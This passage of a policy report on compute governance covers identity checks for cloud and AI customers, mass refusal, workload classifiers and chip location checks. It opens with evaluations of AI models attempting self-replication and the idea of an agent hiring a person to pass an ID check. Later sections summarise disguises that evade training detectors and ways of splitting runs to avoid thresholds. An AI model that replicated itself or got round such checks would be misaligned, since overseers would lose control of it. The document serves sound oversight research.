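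The institute tested five leading models, which could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass the identity checks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. The institute concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves, but were improving quickly.

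In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023, though it still thought a replication attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The 60% figure covers all the skills tested, not just identity checks, and models have become much more capable since. The difficulty agents had with identity checks in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what they can do now.

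An AI agent may not need to pass an identity check itself. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to register web addresses and set up servers for its phishing emails, while people stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. In such a case, the provider checks whatever name the group supplies, and it makes little difference whether a person or a model fills in the form. An agent working for an honest company would also apply in its employer's name, so a provider that tried to exclude all automated applicants would turn away legitimate customers.

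People can also do tasks that an AI can't. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese studio ran dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people. The studio paid real people to make the live video calls, because users took a call as proof that a profile was genuine. If an AI agent with money hired someone to appear at an identity check, the provider would see a real face and a matching passport, and would record the hired person as its customer.

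## What happens when large numbers of people openly refuse?

Some customers refuse openly instead of lying about who they are. They close the form without uploading a passport, take their business elsewhere, or ignore a duty to register. A provider can easily handle one such refusal, because it knows about it and can withhold the service, but a million are harder to handle because no authority can punish that many people and few companies want to lose that many customers.

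### A model of mass refusal

Suppose a law requires people to register, and registering costs each of them $50 in time and trouble. The authority can punish K people a year with a penalty of F. If N people refuse and the authority picks whom to punish at random, each refuser expects to lose

K × F / N

If the authority imposes K = 1,000 penalties a year of F = $10,000 each, the total is $10 million however many people refuse. Each refuser expects to lose $100 if 100,000 people refuse, which is more than the $50 cost of registering, but only $25 if 400,000 refuse. Refusing and registering cost the same when 200,000 people refuse.

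The same law can succeed or fail depending on what people expect others to do. People have good reason to register if they think nearly everyone else will, but they can safely refuse if they expect large numbers of others to refuse.

The authority could respond by announcing the order in which it will punish people. The first 1,000 would be certain to face a $10,000 penalty if they refused, so they would register, and the next 1,000 would then be first in line. But the authority would need a list of everyone who ought to register, and people would have to believe that it would carry out the punishments in the announced order.

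If an intermediary such as a phone company or AI developer cuts off everyone who fails to register, each refuser loses the service no matter how many others refuse. The size of that loss depends on the alternatives. Someone who values the service at $100 a month, and the best registration-free alternative at $90, loses only $10 a month by refusing.

The intermediary, though, loses a customer each time. The table assumes that each one pays $20 a month.

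| Number of refusers | Expected penalty for each, without an intermediary | Yearly revenue an intermediary loses by cutting them off |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $2.4 million |
| 100,000 | $100 | $24 million |
| 200,000 | $50 | $48 million |
| 1 million | $10 | $240 million |

Once about 83,000 customers refuse, an intermediary that expects to lose $20 million by defying the rule would do better to defy it than to comply. It would probably ask the government for a delay or an exemption long before that.

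### American companies and their owners

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies to report their beneficial owners directly to the Treasury's FinCEN, not through an intermediary, with an image of each owner's identity document. Wilfully failing to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison, according to Treasury OIG's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). But no bank or state registry had to cut off a company that didn't report.

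FinCEN considered letting companies report through their annual filings, which could have allowed state registries to hold up companies that left the information out. It rejected the idea because it expected data from state and tribal authorities to be inconsistent.

Companies were slow to report their beneficial owners. Fewer than 10% of nearly 33 million had done so by the summer of 2024, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *CTA Q&A* (2024). PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports* put the total at about 9.5 million of 32.6 million in early December, with another million reports arriving each week. If the other 23 million companies had all refused, and the government had fined 1,000 of them $10,000 each, the expected fine would have been 43 cents per company.

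Many of these companies were late rather than defiant. Most had until 1 January 2025 to report, and a court suspended the duty on 3 December 2024. According to CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025), companies still filed nearly 4.5 million reports between then and 16 January, which companies determined to resist the law would not usually have done.

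By mid-February 2025 the courts had allowed enforcement to resume. Two weeks later the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American companies or their owners, and on 26 March FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted them. The exemption covers more than 99% of the entities that once had to report, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026).

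The Treasury said it wanted to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses. A new administration and several lawsuits probably mattered more than the number of non-filers, though enforcing the law against millions of companies would have been difficult. FinCEN had received more than 16 million reports by the end of 2025, and bills in Congress would require it to delete many of them, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

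Banks still have to ask a company who owns it when it first opens an account. A company that refuses can't get the account, even if others refuse too.

### Guns in Illinois

Illinois banned many semi-automatic weapons in January 2023 but let owners keep those they already had if they registered them before 1 January 2024. By the deadline, 29,357 people had registered 68,992 firearms, according to the Washington Examiner's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*.

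The 1.2% in the headline is a share of all 2.4 million people with a state firearms licence, most of whom probably don't own a banned weapon. Nobody knows how many do. If a fifth of licence holders own one, as a national poll of gun owners suggests, about 6% of those owners registered. A gun dealers' group gave Lincoln Daily News a range of 4% to 8%. But a WBEZ (2024) analysis also cites estimates of only tens of thousands of owners, which would make compliance much higher.

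An unregistered rifle works as well as a registered one, and no company can switch it off. The police would have to find the rifle before they could act, and they don't have a list of who owns one. An earlier WBEZ report (2024) found that the consequences of not registering were minimal and that enforcement depended heavily on where the owner lived. The state police kept the register open after the deadline, and another 6,200 people registered in January.

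Similarly, only 23,847 owners had registered under New York's 2013 law by June 2015, while an industry group estimated that as many as a million people owned weapons the law covered (The Trace, 2015). The group opposed such laws, so its estimate may be high.

### Phone lines in Nigeria

In 2020 Nigeria's government ordered phone companies to link every SIM card to its owner's national identity number, mainly to reduce crime by anonymous callers. In April 2022 it told them to block outgoing calls from lines that were still unlinked, about 73 million out of 198 million, according to Connecting Africa's *Nigeria orders 73M unregistered SIMs disconnected*.

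The regulator ordered a complete block in December 2023. MTN, one of the four phone companies, put 19 million lines through verification. By the end of February it had verified 4.3 million and disconnected 4.2 million, according to Nairametrics (2024). MTN did not expect the disconnections to affect its revenue, which suggests that many of the lines brought in little money. *NIN-SIM linkage* (Akintaro, 2024) reports that MTN had barred 8.6 million lines by May and that the regulator extended the deadline again.

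In July 2024 the companies cut off millions of lines over two days. The regulator then paused the disconnections for fear of unrest and set a final deadline of 14 September, according to ITEdgeNews. So public pressure led the government to relent, whereas under the model the phone companies would have given way first to protect their income.

*Nigeria disconnects unregistered SIM cards* (Chinedu, 2024) reports that owners had linked 153 million of 219 million active lines by September. That was 28 million more than in April 2022, but the linked share had risen only from 63% to 70%. The remaining 66 million lines belonged to fewer than 66 million people, because Nigerians often have several SIM cards. Someone with one linked line could abandon the others with little inconvenience.

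The threat of disconnection got many more people to register than the American and Illinois penalties seem to have. Disconnection also hurt people who had obeyed. BusinessDay interviewed subscribers who said they had linked their lines and lost service anyway.

### Age checks in Britain

Since 25 July 2025, British law has required pornography sites to use effective age checks. A site can turn away a visitor who refuses, but the visitor can go to one that doesn't check, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another computer and can make the visitor appear to be abroad.

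Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after age checks began. Sites that introduced checks lost visitors sharply, while 10 of the 17 sites without checks that Ofcom examined gained visitors. One of them went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

Daily users of VPN apps rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. Earlier Ofcom figures, reported by The Independent (2025), had shown a rise from about 650,000 to 1.4 million, then a fall to 900,000 by November. The newer data, from a different supplier, show a lasting increase but not why people use VPNs. Ofcom's site data leave out visitors who were already connected to a VPN, so some of the missing visits may be hidden. Some people also watched less. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection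 charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down.

Users still completed more than 69 million checks on 32 services of various kinds between July and December 2025. Some sites reported losing revenue, but at least one kept its revenue stable because the users who stayed were more active. A company can therefore lose a third of its visitors without losing the same share of its income.

The regulator has continued to press the sites, and in September 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, was complying (Ofcom, 2026). It has also turned to search engines, because a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites without protections. Google and Bing agreed to look for ways to make such sites harder to find. If they succeed, users who refuse a check will have fewer substitutes.

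BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a government-commissioned survey of 2,299 children, found that 53% had chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check, which doesn't require lying, while 39% had got around a check directly. Only 10% had done so by changing their apparent location. Most of these cases of getting around a check involved simple ones, such as typing in a date of birth.

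### How users reacted to AI identity checks

When Anthropic introduced identity checks for some Claude users in April 2026, people complained online that the checks invaded their privacy. The Free Press Journal reports that some called the requirement a "dealbreaker" and said they were cancelling their subscriptions. In June, ChatGPT users reacted similarly to requests for ID and a selfie. Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026) quotes one who asked how this differed from opening a bank account, and another who suggested switching to a model on their own computer.

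Neither article gives the number of people who left, and there seems to be no published count. Online complaints are a poor substitute, because people may threaten to cancel and then stay, or leave without complaining. Only the developer has the data to measure the effect, which it could do by comparing the cancellation rate of users it asked for ID with that of similar users it didn't ask.

Both companies also limited how many people could refuse. Anthropic asks only some users to verify their identity, and its consumer policy doesn't cover business accounts. According to Huxiu, OpenAI first estimates a ChatGPT user's age from their behaviour. An adult whom it mistakes for a minor can decline the check and still use a restricted version, so OpenAI keeps them as a customer.

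Mass refusal is less of a problem for large compute rentals because they involve few customers, although a single customer that accounts for a third of a provider's income could have as much influence as thousands of small ones. The 2024 Commerce draft would be more vulnerable to mass refusal, because a foreign customer who rents one cheap server could switch providers in an afternoon.

### Downloadable models

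An AI user who refuses an identity check can switch to a downloadable model, whose files anyone can copy and run on their own or rented machines. Users don't need an account with the developer, and the developer can't cut off their access later.

The leading downloadable models are an average of three months behind the most capable models on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models?*, which combined 17 tests and covered older models, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

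A check on the best closed model may therefore delay a determined refuser by months rather than exclude them. The delay can be valuable, for instance by giving software companies time to fix flaws before attackers get a model that can find them. It is less useful when downloadable models already have the capability in question. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will keep an advantage where they can train on feedback from their own users, and that downloadable models will spread in repetitive automated work.

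The largest models need more than a home computer to run. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), according to the investor Tunguz. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 chip holds 80 billion bytes, so a user would need at least 18 chips just to load the model. At $2 per chip-hour, 18 chips would cost about $26,000 a month.

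Most people who refuse would instead pay a hosting company per request, or run a smaller, weaker model at home. A hosting company could ask for ID too, but a customer who objects can look for another host. The US export rule on remote access begins to apply at 758 H100s, far more than eighteen chips, so a host could serve many such customers without reaching the threshold.

People who object to an identity check can switch to downloadable models, which other customers already use for serious work. According to Technically, Alibaba's Qwen family passed a billion downloads by March 2026, and Chinese downloadable models now handle most of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. These figures don't show how many people are refusing identity checks, since one user can download a model many times, and many people choose these models because they are cheap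 or easy to adapt.

### When refusing is reasonable

People have good reasons not to upload a passport. Ofcom's report cites a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord that may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos. Among people Ofcom surveyed who had given up pornography sites because of concerns about proving their age, 76% didn't want to share personal information and 71% didn't trust the companies that run the checks.

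Regulators reply that companies can protect the data. Ofcom found that many services delete it quickly or never receive it, and Britain's privacy regulator says age checks must keep personal information safe. These protections address the fear of leaks better than the objection to being identified at all. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called Britain's plan to bar under-16s from social media "a national ID system by the back door", according to Cybernews' *UK social media ban could expand online age checks*. Its objection would stand even if the data were never stolen, because people would still lose the ability to speak anonymously.

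Others can't comply with identity checks. In Britain, 94% of people aged 16 and over have a passport or driving licence, but about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026). A government can help by issuing free documents, and TLT's *Determining User Age* (2026) notes that some British teenagers can already get a free proof-of-age card. Free cards don't help people whose religion forbids them to be photographed. The US Treasury's Office of Inspector General received a complaint on behalf of such people about the American ownership reports.

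Nigeria made the problem worse by requiring the same identity number for phones, banking and immigration services, so anyone without a number risked losing several of these at once. By April 2022 it had issued about 78 million numbers for a population of more than 200 million.

Identity checks also make political exclusion easier. A government that knows who uses a model can press the developer to cut off the government's critics, and a dissident may reasonably fear that their name will reach the police in their home country. Publishing the grounds for refusing access and allowing independent appeals would reduce this danger, but would help little where the government controls the courts.

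Supporters of checks can answer that having none may be worse. When the export order of June 2026 barred foreigners from Fable 5, everyone lost it because Anthropic couldn't tell who was a foreigner. This is a strong argument for checking people who want an unusually dangerous capability, but a much weaker one for checking someone who wants help with a letter, since there is little reason to cut that person off. Companies that rent thousands of chips also have a weaker claim to anonymity than individuals do, and most have already named their owners to a bank.

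### Proving one fact without giving a name

A privacy-preserving credential would let people pass a check while revealing much less. A passport office or bank checks the person's documents and puts a digitally signed statement on their phone. When a website asks whether the person is over 18, the phone sends a mathematical proof that the signed birth date is early enough, without revealing the date or the person's name. The website can verify the signature without contacting the passport office or bank, so neither learns which site the person is visiting.

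Some designs also give each person a different pseudonym on each website. A person's pseudonym on a given site never changes, so a banned user can't return with a new account, but two sites can't match their records.

Some services already use simpler methods. Several pornography sites told Ofcom that they receive only a pass or fail from the company that runs their checks, although that company may still see the user's face or documents. Two social media services process the user's face on the user's device. Digital identity services, which let people reuse an earlier check, made up only 2% of completed checks on the pornography sites Ofcom analysed, compared with 68% for facial age estimation. One provider dropped the digital identity option after a week because the process was long and users gave up.

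A credential could show that an AI user is an adult or, if an authority would certify it, that the user isn't a foreign person under US export rules. With the second credential, Anthropic might have kept its models running for some Americans in June 2026, but only if they had obtained it beforehand.

This kind of credential is less suitable for a company renting a large cluster. The provider may need to check the company's owners against sanctions lists and detect when two customers share an owner, which is difficult without names. An investigator who later finds misuse also needs to know who was responsible. Some designs let a third party reveal the name under a court order, but users then have to trust that party and the court.

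Credentials still depend on documents, because the issuer must check them before issuing a credential. Credentials also don't stop people from lending their identity to others. Someone who would take a selfie for a friend's account could also unlock a phone for that friend, and the website would have no photograph to examine afterwards.

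## Can a provider tell what a customer is doing after it has been admitted?

A borrowed identity may get a customer past the check, but it doesn't change the work the customer then runs. If a provider could recognise that work without reading the customer's code or data, it would have a second chance to notice the deception. It also needs this ability to apply some rules to honest customers. A company that runs finished models for millions of users can pass 10²⁵ operations within weeks without training anything, so a provider applying a rule about training has to distinguish training a model from running one.

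### What the provider can see

A provider knows from its bills which chips a customer rents and for how long. It also measures power use and the traffic between machines to keep the data centre running, and it usually meters the data that enters and leaves. It can use ordinary software tools to record how busy each chip is and how heavily it uses its memory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that they often collected such readings already, to improve their services. Providers don't normally look at the customer's code, training data or settings.

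In 2024, a very large training run could be expected to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate, with regular traffic patterns between machines and little outside traffic. A service that answers users' requests exchanges data with the internet all the time, and its load rises and falls with demand. Researchers call sorting jobs by these signs "workload classification".

Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what a large job is for. The provider would check the declaration with an automatic classifier, and its staff would follow up on doubtful cases. In earlier research, classifiers distinguished between AI jobs on an MIT supercomputer with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run such test jobs themselves and had no reason to hide anything. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting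 an innocent customer to a regulator.

### An experiment with hidden training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether classification still works when the customer tries to defeat it. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, using machines with up to eight chips. Of these jobs, 867 trained a model, including 421 that were disguised, and 352 ran finished models. The other 185 did something else, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining or video rendering, or left the chip idle.

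The researchers recorded nine readings that the chips report every second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the machine. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the customer's work. The experiments took about 117 chip-hours and produced 445,310 sets of readings.

The classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each run a recording through a series of simple tests and then vote on how to classify it. It uses 166 figures calculated from a short stretch of readings, such as the average power and whether the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The version meant for practical use has two forests. The first separates AI work from other jobs, and the second separates training from inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and memory so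 that it doesn't just learn the characteristics of a particular chip.

The classifier was right on 98.2% of 30-second stretches. It identified 98.9% of the training and misclassified 3.06% of the other work as training. Its accuracy was almost the same on five-second stretches. When the researchers trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time.

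A false-positive rate of 3% can make most alarms false if few customers are secretly training. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 customers once each, and ten of them are secretly training. It would catch about ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three out of four alarms would be false. Repeated testing helps if the errors are random, but not if a customer's legitimate work always looks like training.

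### How well the disguises worked

In each of the study's five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises, tried them on the existing classifier and then retrained it. This produced 20 families of disguise. To imitate a customer who invents a new kind of disguise, they also tested the classifier on each family after training it only on the others.

| Kind of disguise | Detected by a classifier that knew only ordinary work | Detected by a classifier that knew other disguises |
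|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 72–100% | over 99% |
| Using inside knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time. It detected unfamiliar disguises 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% including those based on inside knowledge.

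Rahman and Tajdari describe a disaster scenario in which a developer has inside knowledge because it has stolen the regulator's classifier. But they have released their own classifier so that others can try to defeat it. This is a sensible way to find its weaknesses, so long as providers use a different version that they keep secret and update often.

Hiding training also makes it less efficient for the customer. After a model processes a batch of text in training, the computer has to work out how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computing as processing the text. A customer can disguise this work by slowing it down or mixing it with other work, but can't skip it.

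*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested four disguises on a single chip and found that they cut training speed by 28% to 69%. With that slowdown, the start-up with an $8.6 million bill would have to pay between $12 million and $28 million for the same training. A well-funded developer might accept that, but it would also have to wait longer or rent more chips, and a bigger order attracts more attention.

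Rahman and Tajdari tested only one machine at a time, but large training runs use thousands of connected machines. They expect the traffic between machines to make larger runs easier to recognise, which is plausible. They also didn't test services with many simultaneous users, which are probably the most common innocent use of a large cluster. The provider also has to be able to trust the readings. A cloud customer normally controls only its own software, but one that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system may be able to tamper with the readings.

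Training and inference may also become more alike, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between them may then stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from the results, so much of the training run consists of inference.

### One training run at four providers

A customer can also split a job among several providers, so that each sees exactly what its own part involves but not the whole job. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and a developer places the same order as the start-up, 2,000 chips for 90 days, with each of four providers at the same time. Each provider trains a copy of the same model on a quarter of the data, and the copies regularly combine what they have learned.

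| | What each provider sees | All four together |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Chip-hours | 4.32 million | 17.3 million |
| Operations | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of the threshold | 62% | 249% |
| Bill at $2 per chip-hour | $8.6 million | $34.6 million |

Every provider could correctly measure the job and classify it as training, yet none would have to run a check. The developer could also use the providers one after another, moving the partly trained model every 90 days. That would take almost a year, but the providers' computers would hardly need to communicate.

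In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that splitting a training run across providers would be impractical for the most advanced models. They expected each generation to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below a threshold set just above existing models. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations weakens this argument, because a developer that can make a strong model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations needs only a few medium-sized orders for compute.

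Splitting a training run isn't by itself evidence of evasion. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that large companies may divide a run among several sites because they can't get enough electricity at one. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes how university researchers in Wisconsin trained models with spare chip time at 13 sites to show that training doesn't have to be centralised. A provider would have to ask a customer why it had split the work.

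### Training with little communication

Splitting a training run between distant data centres used to be difficult because the copies of the model had to exchange updates after every step. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If each site sent that much every ten seconds, it would send about 1,700 terabytes a day. An ordinary internet connection can't carry that much traffic, and any provider would notice it.

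Newer methods let each copy train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that these methods often cut communication by as much as a factor of 500, which would reduce the example to about 3.5 terabytes a day. In one training run over the internet, the copies of INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

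Developers can also compress the updates. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a run that compressed them about 146-fold with little loss of quality. If a developer could combine both savings in full, which is uncertain at this scale, each site would send about 24 gigabytes a day, less than many honest customers send.

Training runs that use these methods are still much smaller than ordinary ones. The largest published run that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the threshold in the example. Rahman's estimates for larger runs come from a simulator based on much smaller experiments. Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows, so a developer with four large sites loses less than one with hundreds of small ones.

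### The case that providers could detect splitting

Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could catch both kinds of splitting with fairly crude measurements. A provider would look at a job's total compute, its rate of computing and the speed of the connections between its machines. It would treat the job as training if all three were high, and as possible training if only one or two were.

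Disguises matter less here, because a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computing that training requires. Rahman and Tajdari, however, think this scheme would fail if customers could hide training from their hosts. The disagreement is partly about the burden of inspections. Crude measurements can be hard to fool, but they lead to more inspections of honest customers than a better classifier would.

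Seferis and Fist's method next adds up each customer's possible training jobs across all providers. It counts consecutive jobs together, along with simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. The customer is inspected if the total passes the threshold or if the combined rate is high enough to reach it too soon.

Seferis and Fist would set the rate so low that a customer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a leading model, which would be out of date by then. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, reaching 10²⁵ operations in three years takes about 260 chips. Each of the four providers would therefore notice its 2,000-chip order immediately, without sharing records. But 260 chips rent for about $380,000 a month, and many honest companies do work of that size. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be about 2,600 chips, and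 the providers would notice the four orders only if they combined their records.

The argument depends on cooperation among a small group of providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support the most advanced training, that all of them identify their customers, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. The assumption of fewer than ten providers now looks weaker, because specialised cloud companies are signing very large deals and a lower threshold includes smaller providers.

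Seferis and Fist accept that their method fails if the parts of a run can train almost without communicating, but they think this is unlikely for the largest models, since even a thousandfold reduction would leave a lot of data, sent at regular intervals. Rahman is more pessimistic about traffic monitoring because customers can make the traffic small and irregular. Rahman would rely instead on chip registries, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. A developer that uses many sites needs more staff and suppliers, any of whom might report it.

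### What providers would have to share

To catch the four-provider customer, someone would need to see at least these facts together:

- who the customer is and who ultimately owns it
- how many chips it rented, of what kind and on which dates
- how much compute each job used, and whether the job looked like training
- how much data the job exchanged with outside computers, when, and with which addresses

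The providers would also have to keep these records for customers below the threshold, since each part of a split run is below it. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends monitoring such customers partly for this reason. Nobody would need to share code, training data or the model.

Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. As with matching customer lists, a developer could defeat this by using a different shell company at each provider, unless the identifiers were based on the real owner. If they weren't, the best remaining clue would be the traffic, such as two providers seeing data pass between their customers at the same times.

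Antitrust law makes it risky for providers to exchange this information directly. They are competitors, and they could use a list of each other's customers, with the size and dates of their orders, to divide up the market or keep prices high. An agreement among them to refuse a particular customer could also look like an illegal boycott. Heim and colleagues mention antitrust only briefly, and propose a technical system that would let providers exchange information without exposing their customers' business.

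It would be safer for each provider to report to a regulator or an independent body, which would add up the figures and tell a provider only that a customer needed a closer look. Each provider would then decide for itself what to do. A law requiring the reports would protect providers more than a voluntary scheme would, at least in the country that passed it.

Privacy law matters more for data about people than for records of chip-hours. Directors' names, owners' addresses and some internet addresses are personal data under European law, and replacing a name with a code doesn't change this if someone can still link the code to the person. European courts have twice struck down agreements that allowed personal data to flow to the United States, because the agreements did not protect Europeans' rights well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report customers from allied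 countries to those customers' own governments, which would share some information with the US government. Many providers have also promised customers confidentiality by contract, as data centres in Malaysia have, and would need a legal duty or new contracts before they could report anything.

### Customers that own their chips

A developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to classify its work. It could send readings from its chips to an inspector, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls the machine can forge them, or replay old readings from a permitted job. An inspector might therefore prefer a sensor that the developer can't tamper with.

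Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. It caught the disguise that was hardest to detect 48% to 88% of the time when that disguise was new to it. This rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to look for one brief, distinctive step in training.

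*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that learns only from recordings of a developer's permitted work, with no examples of training, and flags anything that looks different. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the inspector has to record the permitted work first, and if the developer secretly trains during this recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses the training without giving any sign that something is wrong.

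Both studies measured a single chip, and attaching a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be impractical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines readings from a meter for a whole building. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. In simulated data, a method that looked for this rhythm in the meter readings detected at least 96% of undisguised training. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of the runs.

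In small tests, that disguise also made the developer use roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines the related question of how much computing a given record of power use could conceal.

All of these sensors require access to the site. A government can demand access at home or negotiate it by treaty, but a developer in a country that refuses inspectors can keep them out.

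### Encrypted computing

Some customers don't want their provider to be able to read their code or data. Newer processors, including the H100, offer "confidential computing", which keeps both inside a protected area that the provider's staff and software can't open. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to use it, as do AI developers worried about theft.

The provider still knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, so it can apply a threshold based on chip-hours. It can also measure power and network traffic from outside, but it may lose some of the detailed readings from inside the chip, which could reveal something about the customer's work. In a doubtful case, it can't look at the job without the customer's cooperation, even with a court order.

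In principle, the same protection could also help an honest customer prove that it ran a required safety test, because the chip could certify this without showing the provider the model. Heim and colleagues described this in 2024 as promising but not yet ready for regular use.

### Misuse that needs little compute

A provider might measure everything correctly and still have no reason to stop a dangerous customer. The customer who used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses needed about an hour of an existing model's time. A provider classifying this job would have correctly labeled it inference.

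Users can increasingly make a finished model more capable without training it further. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can do this by giving the model more time to think or connecting it to other software, at a small fraction of the cost of training a new one. In one case, a model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models by combining many of its own answers. A user with a downloadable model can also remove its safety training, which Seferis and Fist note can be easy and cheap. All this can happen on a handful of chips, far below any threshold that a compute provider could reasonably apply. The developer of a closed model can at least examine the requests, but a company that only rents out the chips sees a small customer running an ordinary job.

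## Can permits be built into the chips themselves?

A data centre operator that refuses inspections can also withhold its records. Some researchers and members of Congress want the chips themselves to provide the missing evidence, or to stop working without a valid permit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy from April 2026, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, including the three main proposals. A "near-term" rating means engineers could build the mechanism without new basic research. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

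| Proposal | What the authority gets or gives | If the owner refuses | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A signed reply from the chip, and its delay | The chip goes silent and someone has to investigate | Near-term in software |
| Expiring licence | Signed permission for a period or an amount of compute | The chip slows down or stops | Requires R&D |
| Signed usage report | A record of what the chip has run | The report is missing or doesn't match | Requires R&D |

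### Finding a chip by signal delay

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a regulator could use this limit to check a chip's location. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. In practice, the server would send a fresh random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key stored inside. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number rules out a reply recorded earlier.

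The server measures the delay. The signal has to go out and come back, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore, and a data centre claims that its chips are across the border in Johor, Malaysia. If one of the chips replies in 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

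The limit would be 1,000 kilometres if signals travelled only through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its full speed. But an evader could put the chip farther away than that by using a radio link, where signals travel at nearly full speed. The 10 milliseconds also include the time the chip takes to sign its reply, so the chip is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres.

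A chip's owner can delay its reply to make it seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) objects that evaders would route the signal through another computer. That objection has less force against this method than against location checks that use ordinary internet addresses, because a detour adds delay. Rerouting would help only if the other computer could sign with the chip's secret key.

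A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,750 kilometres of the server, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen, and a busy network could easily cause that delay even if the chip is close. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, or other servers can run the test.

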